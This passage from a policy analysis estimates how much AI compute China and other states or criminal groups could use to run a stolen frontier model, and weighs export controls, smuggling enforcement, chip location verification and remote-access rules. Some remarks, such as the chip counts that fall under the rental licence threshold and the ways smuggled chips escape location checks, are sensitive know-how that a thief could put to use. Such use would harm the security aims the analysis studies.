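All of these totals probably understate China's capacity to run a stolen model. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 on the usual measure, but IFP estimates that it is about 20% faster at inference. Measured by inference speed, China's 1.5 million H20s are worth 1.8 million H100s, about as much as its whole domestic stock on the usual measure. The H20 loses this advantage when processing long prompts, which takes more arithmetic, and when serving many users in large batches. Still, the H20, which Washington allowed Nvidia to sell to China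 until April 2025, is fairly well suited to inference, a thief's main use of a stolen model.

### Huawei's output and the memory limit

Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. But much of Huawei's output relied on dies (single pieces of processor silicon) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In 2024, TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through a Chinese proxy company in breach of the export rules. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and Heim estimated that the whole batch was equivalent to about a million H100s.

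The Ascend chips in Zakaria's count contain about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC's batch could in principle have supplied all of them. The US tightened the rules for chip manufacturers in January 2025, but Huawei still had the dies.

Huawei also depended on foreign high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, just before the American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026, when it should make 1.5 million Ascends worth 880,000 H100e:

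- 750,000 chips use slower memory that a Chinese company can supply.
- 430,000 use stockpiled foreign HBM or HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

A little over 40% of that output, measured by rated speed, depends on foreign memory. Once the stockpile of foreign memory runs out, Huawei has to get more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Chinese suppliers, smuggle it in, or build more chips with the slower memory, which is adequate for processing prompts but poor for generating answers.

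Manufacturing yield is a further limit. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI uses a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. Huawei's newest Ascend uses dies of about 400 mm², down from 665 mm². At the same defect rate, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. Each working die has less room for computing, but Huawei gets more usable silicon from each wafer.

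For now, memory supply limits Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips more than die supply does. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese-made HBM, to make around a million H100e a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for running a stolen model, the same chips would equal 2.8 million H100s. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still far fewer than Nvidia but several times China's stock today. The memory limit therefore restricts a Chinese thief much more in the next two years than it will at the end of the decade.

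The rated speed of Huawei's Ascend chips overstates how well they can train a successor to a stolen model. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete the run and returned to Nvidia chips. Running a finished model is easier, and Huawei's own tests on DeepSeek's models suggest that Ascends do it well.

### What happened to the H200

The H200 was the largest possible addition to China's stock of compute in 2026. In January, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny export licences for the chip and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Sales to China and Macau couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their own customers, and chips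 that passed through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, according to records that a House committee released in November. The records cover Nvidia and AMD licences from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries read "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

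In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing required its own import licences and allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

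By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and Reuters reported that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 25 would cover only about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have counted the rest as sales, or the 600,000 may include chips that buyers had only ordered.

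If the chips are there, they matter a good deal after a theft. The Chinese government could let them into the mainland within days, and the US government has no practical way to get them back. They would add about a fifth to the stock China probably has at the end of 2026.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had largely refused the deliveries even before that.

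As of December 2026, the January policy still permits sales, but Nvidia isn't selling the chips and Beijing mostly isn't letting them in. Refusing new licences would therefore change little this month. It would matter if Nvidia resumed shipments and Beijing let the chips in, and a theft might give Beijing a reason to do so. The November rule on foreign data centres is also in force, though BIS is taking comments until January 18, 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

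Huang's argument about Huawei raises the question of whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. IFP thinks they would add to them, because even Huawei's peak production will fall well short of Chinese demand, and Beijing can require companies to buy domestic chips anyway. That seems right while memory limits Huawei's output, but it would be less clear if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell.

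### The arithmetic of tightening

China's stock of chips after a given number of months is

stock = existing stock − retirements + licensed imports + smuggled imports + domestic output

New controls affect the two import terms almost immediately but take years to affect domestic output, because Chinese factories keep the equipment they have already installed. The formula does not include rented chips.

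The cases below run from the end of 2026 and compare looser and tighter controls. The starting figures follow from the estimates above, but the forecasts are assumptions chosen to show how the terms interact:

- The existing stock is 3 million H100e. This is the roughly 1.85 million in China a year earlier, plus Huawei's 880,000 for 2026 and about 300,000 from other sources after retirements.
- Retirements take 5% of the starting stock each year.
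- With looser controls, Nvidia resumes sales and Beijing admits 300,000 H200s a year. With tighter controls, China gets none.
- Smugglers bring in 400,000 H100e a year, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and tighter enforcement halves that.
- All Chinese chipmakers together produce 1 million H100e in 2027, 1.8 million in 2028 and 3 million in 2029. Tighter limits on equipment and HBM have no effect in 2027, then cut output by 10% in 2028 and 30% in 2029.

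| Millions of H100e | 12 months, looser | 12 months, tighter | 36 months, looser | 36 months, tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Retirements | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Licensed imports | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Smuggled imports | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Domestic output | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Stock at the end | 4.55 | 4.05 | 10.45 | 7.85 |

After 12 months, tighter controls leave China with 500,000 fewer H100e than it would otherwise have, a reduction of 11%, but its stock still grows by about a third over the year. The reduction is smaller than the uncertainty about how much compute China has now. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

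After 36 months, the gap is 2.6 million H100e, or 25%. Lower domestic output accounts for 1.1 million of that, almost all of it in the third year.

The result for the first year depends most on licensed sales. If the 879,000 chips that BIS approved in six months all reached the mainland during 2027, and each counted as one H100, the looser case would end the year at about 5.1 million H100 equivalents. Tighter controls would then cut the stock by about a fifth. Deciding whether to sell H200s could matter more in 2027 than halving smuggling, provided Beijing wanted the chips.

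Domestic output matters more in the longer case, and its forecast is much less certain. If Chinese memory makers fell a year behind schedule, output over the three years would drop from 5.8 million to perhaps 3.5 million, even without new controls. If they met the most optimistic forecasts, controls on imported chips would matter little by 2030.

### Before a theft or after it

If a Chinese thief stole a model at the end of 2029, China would have 10.45 million H100e on the day of the theft, or 7.85 million if the United States had tightened its controls three years earlier. If the United States waited until the theft to end licensed sales and halve smuggling, it would keep out about 250,000 H100e over the next six months, or roughly 2% of China's stock.

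Based on the lag that CAISI and Epoch AI measured, a stolen model would keep a Chinese laboratory ahead of its own work for about six months. Tighter limits on equipment would have almost no effect in that time. Nearly all of the benefit from controlling physical chips therefore comes from what governments do before a theft, when they don't know whether there will be one. The TSMC dies are an example, since the rule that followed couldn't recover them.

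A government could still have reason to tighten chip controls after a theft, if it expects more thefts or fears that the stolen model would speed up Chinese research for years. But it shouldn't expect the new rules to limit what the thief does with the model in the first few months.

### Moving chips to the stolen model

Even a 25% smaller stock may not limit a state much, because the state can take chips from other work. In the earlier table of chip requirements, a research laboratory with 30,000 agents needs 15,000 H200s to run a model the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. That is 0.5% of a stock of 3 million H100e. If China moved a tenth of its stock to the stolen model, and those chips ran it as well as H200s do, China could run around 600,000 agents at once. A model several times larger might cut that to 100,000 or 200,000.

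Going by Corvino's figures, many of the chips could come from idle capacity. If only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, the state could run the stolen model without shutting down much else. But some idle chips are in transit or in unfinished data centres, and companies keep others in reserve for busy hours. The state would also have to adapt the model to several kinds of chip and would need chips with fast links between them.

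The chips belong mostly to companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which have their own customers. Beijing already decides which foreign chips these companies may import, so it could presumably make them give up some capacity for a national project. The companies might not object to serving their customers the stolen model if it were better than their own, although doing so openly would reveal the theft.

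A company that stole a model without its government's help would have far less compute. A company like MiniMax or Z.ai could rent only around 10,000 H100s with its research budget. Tighter controls could make it hard for a company of that size to expand, even if China as a whole had plenty of chips.

### Other thieves

Russia, Iran and North Korea have much less compute than China. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. China has 5%, which leaves under a quarter for everyone else, including xAI, the smaller cloud companies, Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. Russia, Iran and North Korea probably hold only a small part of that.

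Russia, Iran and North Korea have small stocks of advanced AI chips. They make none themselves and import almost none under license, so nearly all growth in their stocks has to come from smuggling. Export controls therefore have more influence over their stocks than over China's, but most of the controls that could limit them are already in place. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Iran and North Korea in its list of restricted countries, and the United States has tightly restricted technology exports to Russia since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Further rules would add little unless they improved enforcement.

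These countries may not need many chips either. At $30,000 each, the 600 H200s needed to run a hacking campaign with 1,200 agents would cost $18 million, and a smuggler might charge up to twice that. North Korea could afford it, given that the FBI blamed it in February 2025 for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. A shipment of 600 chips would be about 0.2% of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled to China in 2025.

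Serving a stolen model to a whole economy or training a successor would take thousands or tens of thousands of chips, along with power and engineers. Export controls could plausibly keep Iran or North Korea below that level for years. This may be the clearest case of controls limiting what a state does with a stolen model.

A criminal group could start with a single server of eight H200s, which would cost about $240,000 at $30,000 per chip. The server could run perhaps 16 agents on V4 Pro. If the group's members lived in a country outside the restrictions, they could buy it legally. Expanding to hundreds of chips would be harder because of the cost and because large orders attract attention. A group that mainly wanted money might do better to sell the weights.

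### If the thief passes the weights on

If the first thief sold or gave away the model, that thief's own chips would largely stop mattering. Criminals with one server could sell it to a state with the equivalent of 3 million H100 chips, and a state could give it to an ally or to a hacking group working on the state's behalf. The limit on harm would then depend on how much compute was available to the best-equipped holder of a copy. If China had the weights, it could also run the model for Russia or Iran on Chinese chips without sharing the weights themselves.

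Publishing the weights would go further, because anyone could then run the model on their own chips or pay a hosting company to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to work out who would gain most. The paper is about developers who choose whether to release a model, but the effect on access is the same if a thief releases it. For each group, the gain at a given date is

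gain from publication = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, t is time in years, and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise get an equally good model by theft, distillation or its own research. A group with a high λ gains little, since it would probably have had such a model by then anyway.

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, publication gives the adversaries 39% of the model's full value to them and defenders 50%. For opportunistic criminals, who have hardly any other route, λ is near zero and the gain is close to 100%. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but the order seems plausible because a large Chinese laboratory would gain less from someone else's publication than a fraud ring would.

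Commey notes that a released model that needs a lot of compute, such as Kimi K3, becomes useful to a group only once the group can run it. Chip controls could therefore delay its use in restricted countries while defenders elsewhere began using it immediately. The delay would be short for anyone who needed only one server. It would also shrink as programmers compressed the weights and distilled smaller versions, and many people could share that work once the weights were public.

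American export law does little to restrict stolen weights themselves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the unenforced 2025 control on the weights of advanced closed models. If enforced, that control might at least have discouraged American companies from hosting published copies.

Tighter chip controls might also make a thief more likely to publish the weights. A thief who can't run the model widely gives up less by publishing it than one with plenty of compute. Publishing could also still hurt the developer, which would lose customers to free copies. Nobody has tested whether thieves would reason this way. But a government would have to consider the risk before cutting off a thief's chips, because once the weights were public, the controls would have to work against everyone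 who wanted to misuse the model.

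## How many chips are smuggled and whether enforcement can stop it

The forecast of China's stock assumed that smugglers bring in 400,000 H100e a year and that tighter enforcement could halve that. Nobody can observe either number directly. In November 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, was still saying that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

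### Counting what smugglers hide

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. Its later study put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Some of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where the researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed about 1,200 chips per listing for whole servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s in total. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have or that another seller has also listed, and CNAS (2025) calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

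Epoch AI combined two calculations to reach its figure of 660,000 H100e. One multiplies the number of dealers in China by their yearly sales. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This calculation gave about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

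The other calculation starts from cases that prosecutors or journalists have described. In simplified form it is

smuggled total = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Known smuggling cases total about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If half of those chips reached China and 25% of all smuggling is detected, about 560,000 H100e were smuggled into China. The estimate falls to 180,000 if 80% is detected and rises to 1.4 million if only 10% is. Epoch AI's full model gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI chose 25% partly because authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Chip smuggling could easily be harder or easier to detect than either, so the median is only a reasonable guess.

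The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three main estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

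Epoch AI's total in H100 equivalents is higher mainly because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk extended CNAS's figure for 2024 into 2025, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for its count of dealers.

Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $30,000 per chip, the difference would pay for a little over 100,000 chips. Trade records can also disagree without any smuggling, for example when goods pass through a third port and the two customs services assign them to different countries. But if smuggling explains most of the gap, this route carried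 about half as many chips as the low end of Epoch AI's range.

### What the courts have shown

In the largest case with a guilty plea, the Texas company Hao Global admitted its part in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, but the total includes attempted exports. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal suggests reached China.

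The biggest indictment came in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. They included a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Epoch AI's summary of the unproven allegations says the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and brokers passed most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers went to China in April and May 2025, which is about 16,000 chips on Epoch AI's assumptions about price.

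Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under investigation, but no charges have been made public. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia's inspections accounted for about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in a warehouse, or in data centres that the inspectors didn't visit. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after some inspections were blocked. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still looking into it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

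The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of known smuggling cases. If a court acquitted the Supermicro defendants and Megaspeed's chips were found in Malaysia, most of the evidence from known cases would be gone, although dealers in Shenzhen would still be selling controlled chips.

Convictions wouldn't show how many chips are smuggled either, because they cover only the smugglers who got caught, and they come late. BIS held shipments to the Supermicro defendants' front company long before the indictment made the case public. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or just more investigators. Cases can also overlap with press reports. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold over $1 billion of chips in China between April and July 2025, and some of those chips may have been in the servers described in the Supermicro indictment.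 But catching one large operation can expose years of earlier shipments, so a few cases might cover a substantial part of the trade.

### What smuggled chips could run

A small operation could get the chips it needs from one ordinary deal. A hacking campaign of 1,200 agents needs an estimated 600 H200s, so Hao Global's 1,776 chips would be enough for about three. One dealer told the New York Times about a single order of 2,000 chips.

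Smugglers moved an estimated 280,000 chips in 2025. If enforcement stopped 90% of a trade that size, 28,000 chips a year would still get through. A research laboratory running 30,000 agents needs about 15,000 H200s, so it could equip itself by buying more than half of that year's supply. A public service writing 93,000 answers at once would need 46,500, which is more than would get through in a year. A hacking campaign needs only 600 chips, and keeping those out would take almost perfect enforcement, which no customs service achieves for any popular product.

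The public service in that example would reach perhaps 17 million people a day. A national service reaching 500 million would need roughly 30 times as many chips, or between 53,000 and 1.4 million, depending on the chip and the quality of the software. The 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate might not be enough, and companies are already using them. Stopping most smuggling could therefore matter for a national service, especially if China's own chipmakers stayed short of memory.

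### What a theft would do to the price

Epoch AI says chips could resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A thief with a stolen frontier model could do more valuable work on each chip, so he would have reason to outbid other buyers. At five times the ordinary price, 600 H200s would cost $90 million. That is a lot for a criminal group, but less than the cost of training a leading model and well within a state's means.

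High prices would hurt a mid-sized company more than a large one. Z.ai's research computing budget of $216 million would buy 3,600 H200s at double the usual price and 1,440 at five times the usual price. Even if enforcement only raises smugglers' risk, and therefore their prices, it could keep such a company from scaling up.

Smuggling can also grow quickly when demand does. The billion dollars of sales reported by the Financial Times came in the three months after Washington restricted the H20, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when it lifted the restriction. A theft would probably increase smuggling in much the same way. Even before smuggling increased, the thief could buy chips already in China, where selling them is legal and American enforcement has no power to stop it.

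### Inspectors, sellers and informants

In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described BIS's resources as "extremely constrained" and a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible. David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee in February 2026 that the government was stepping up its efforts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Licensing some sales adds to the work because, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, officials then have to check that buyers keep to the licence conditions as well as look for smugglers. After a theft, extra staff would be most useful for stopping shipments in transit, because a conviction two years later would come after the stolen model had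 lost its lead.

Congress has also considered paying informants. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House, would give them 10% to 30% of any fine their information led to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A $100 million fine could therefore earn a warehouse manager at least $10 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of any credible report, which is another reason it would need more people. Paying informants is one of the few remedies that might catch a small purchase, because an employee can recognize a suspicious order of any size.

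Sellers could check their customers more carefully. According to a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, many export rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer and the intended use. A seller may need to take extra care where diversion is likely. Huang told the committee that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". If so, checks on Nvidia's direct customers won't find the smuggler unless each reseller also has to check its own customers.

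Inspections have a mixed record. Nvidia insists on site visits for some large orders, but one broker's $120 million order went through anyway. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, told a House committee that smugglers had deceived inspectors, and that The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of completing deals worth over $100 million. Stricter checks also burden honest buyers. The November BIS rule restricts remote access and requires licences for chip exports to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with an office in Malaysia said that customers who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of compliance.

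Requiring companies to report missing chips would give officials information that the companies may prefer to keep quiet. Under such a rule, Nvidia would have had to tell the government promptly when its inspectors found far fewer chips at Megaspeed than Megaspeed had bought. Officials could use such a report to stop later shipments, though it wouldn't recover the missing chips.

### How a chip can show where it is

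All of these remedies rely on people noticing that something is wrong. Location verification would have the chips report it themselves. The main method uses trusted computers at known locations, called landmark servers. A server sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. Because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, the time sets a limit on the distance:

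greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point, so the chip can't be in China. Timings from several servers narrow the area further.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because network congestion or the chip's owner can delay it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore warns against treating a long delay as evidence that a chip is outside a forbidden region. The system has to require each owner to prove that the chip is somewhere permitted, and treat failure to do so as a reason to investigate.

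Estimates of how precisely a chip can be located vary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometres). *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports locating an older Nvidia V100 to within 270 kilometres using 167 landmarks, and a B200 to within 44 kilometres. Any of these would distinguish Malaysia from China, but 270 kilometres isn't precise enough for a data centre in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using satellite signals in such places,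 though the owner would probably have to install an antenna.

According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, location verification would need fewer than 500 landmark servers to cover the world. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted in the article thinks the chip update would be fairly easy to write. A small team has already shown the method working on an H100.

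Making location verification secure against a determined state is harder. A state that could forge a chip's signature could make the chip appear to be in a permitted country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against reverting to older firmware probably isn't strong enough, so a reliable system might need new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a more modest standard, like the one nuclear inspectors use, in which tampering can be possible as long as it leaves evidence. That seems adequate for catching resellers, who lose their supply once Nvidia or BIS becomes suspicious, but it would do less against a state that already has all the chips it wants.

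The Foundation for American Innovation says a firmware update could in principle locate chips that Nvidia has already exported. This could help with chips whose owners cooperate, but someone holding smuggled chips has no reason to install the update or let the chips respond to location checks. A missing response would not reveal where a chip was, and chips also stop responding when they break or their owners retire them. Even if officials learned which building a chip was in, that knowledge alone would not stop it from running the stolen model.

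### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported advanced AI chips, and would make companies report credible signs of diversion. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the last committee chairman whose consent it needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It wasn't yet law in early December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

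Commerce would largely determine how strict the rule is. The bill calls for location verification "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate", as quoted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). ZDNet Korea reported that the March version didn't force companies to install tracking technology and let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements. Eastland describes the December version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, says periodic on-site audits would also qualify, which would suit data centres that keep their chips offline. But if Commerce accepted a yearly audit, a buyer could pass chips to a thief soon after one, possibly without anyone noticing until the stolen model was out of date.

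Nvidia objected to the idea with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A feature that lets an outsider shut down a chip could also let a hacker do it. The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill expressly rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. An industry group that includes Nvidia separately objected that chip tracking was untested and perhaps not technically feasible.

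Nvidia made that second objection harder to defend on November 30, three days before Huang's hearing, when it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install this free program on their servers so they can show BIS auditors what chips they have and where. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, probably a few percent of the world's AI compute at most. The company hasn't said when the requirement will start or which chips it will include.

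The tool collects data from H100s and H200s, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The demonstration on an H100 suggests that Nvidia could extend the check to older chips. Unless it does, an H200 smuggled out of a Malaysian data centre next year will be harder to trace than a B200, although either could run a stolen model.

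### Chips that need a licence to run

A chip could instead stop working when its licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip. Each counts down an allowance as the chip computes, and the owner needs a new digital licence when the allowance is used up. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Unlike location checks, this design would let a government that learned of a theft take away compute the thief was already using, by refusing to renew the licences.

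No working prototype exists. One estimate is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that such chips would take another four years to become common. Nvidia's warning about kill switches applies to this design, since an error or a hacker could disable a hospital's computers. Foreign customers might also prefer Huawei to a supplier whose government could switch off their chips. The Chip Security Act doesn't require anything like it, and a later law that did wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in China.

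## Whether a thief could rent the chips instead

A thief who can't buy or smuggle enough chips might rent them abroad and use them remotely. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips already make up more than a third of the compute Chinese companies use.

### How renting came under the rules

BIS used to treat rented computing power as outside export law because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

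In October 2023 BIS banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't expressly cover a Malaysian data centre that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

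The Commerce Department (2024) proposed making American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers were. According to the National Law Review's summary, the proposal would also have let the department bar certain foreign users and required reports when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with hacking. It doesn't seem to have taken effect. In February 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran) still described cloud services as lacking a dedicated system of controls.

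BIS went a little further in May 2025, warning that supplying chips or computing services to train AI models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries was a red flag for military-intelligence use or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that need special licences, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Both this guidance and the reporting duty proposed in 2024 concerned training. Neither addressed renting servers only to run a model, which someone with stolen weights can do without training anything.

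The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power over rented computing. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate still hadn't passed it in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

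BIS had backed the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. It then issued the November rule without the extra authority, so WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to enforce every part of the rule. The BIS (2026) announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

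### What the November rule still allows

The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in certain countries, or whose parent companies are. There are 22 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). For each chip,

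TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The National Law Review calculates that exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s.

The hacking campaign in the earlier table, with 1,200 agents running at once, needed 600 H200s, which would fall below the threshold. The research laboratory with 30,000 agents needed 15,000 H200s, about 20 times the threshold. A thief couldn't count on getting the full allowance at any one data centre, though, because the threshold applies to the total that the data centre provides to all companies from the listed countries, and linked data centres count as one.

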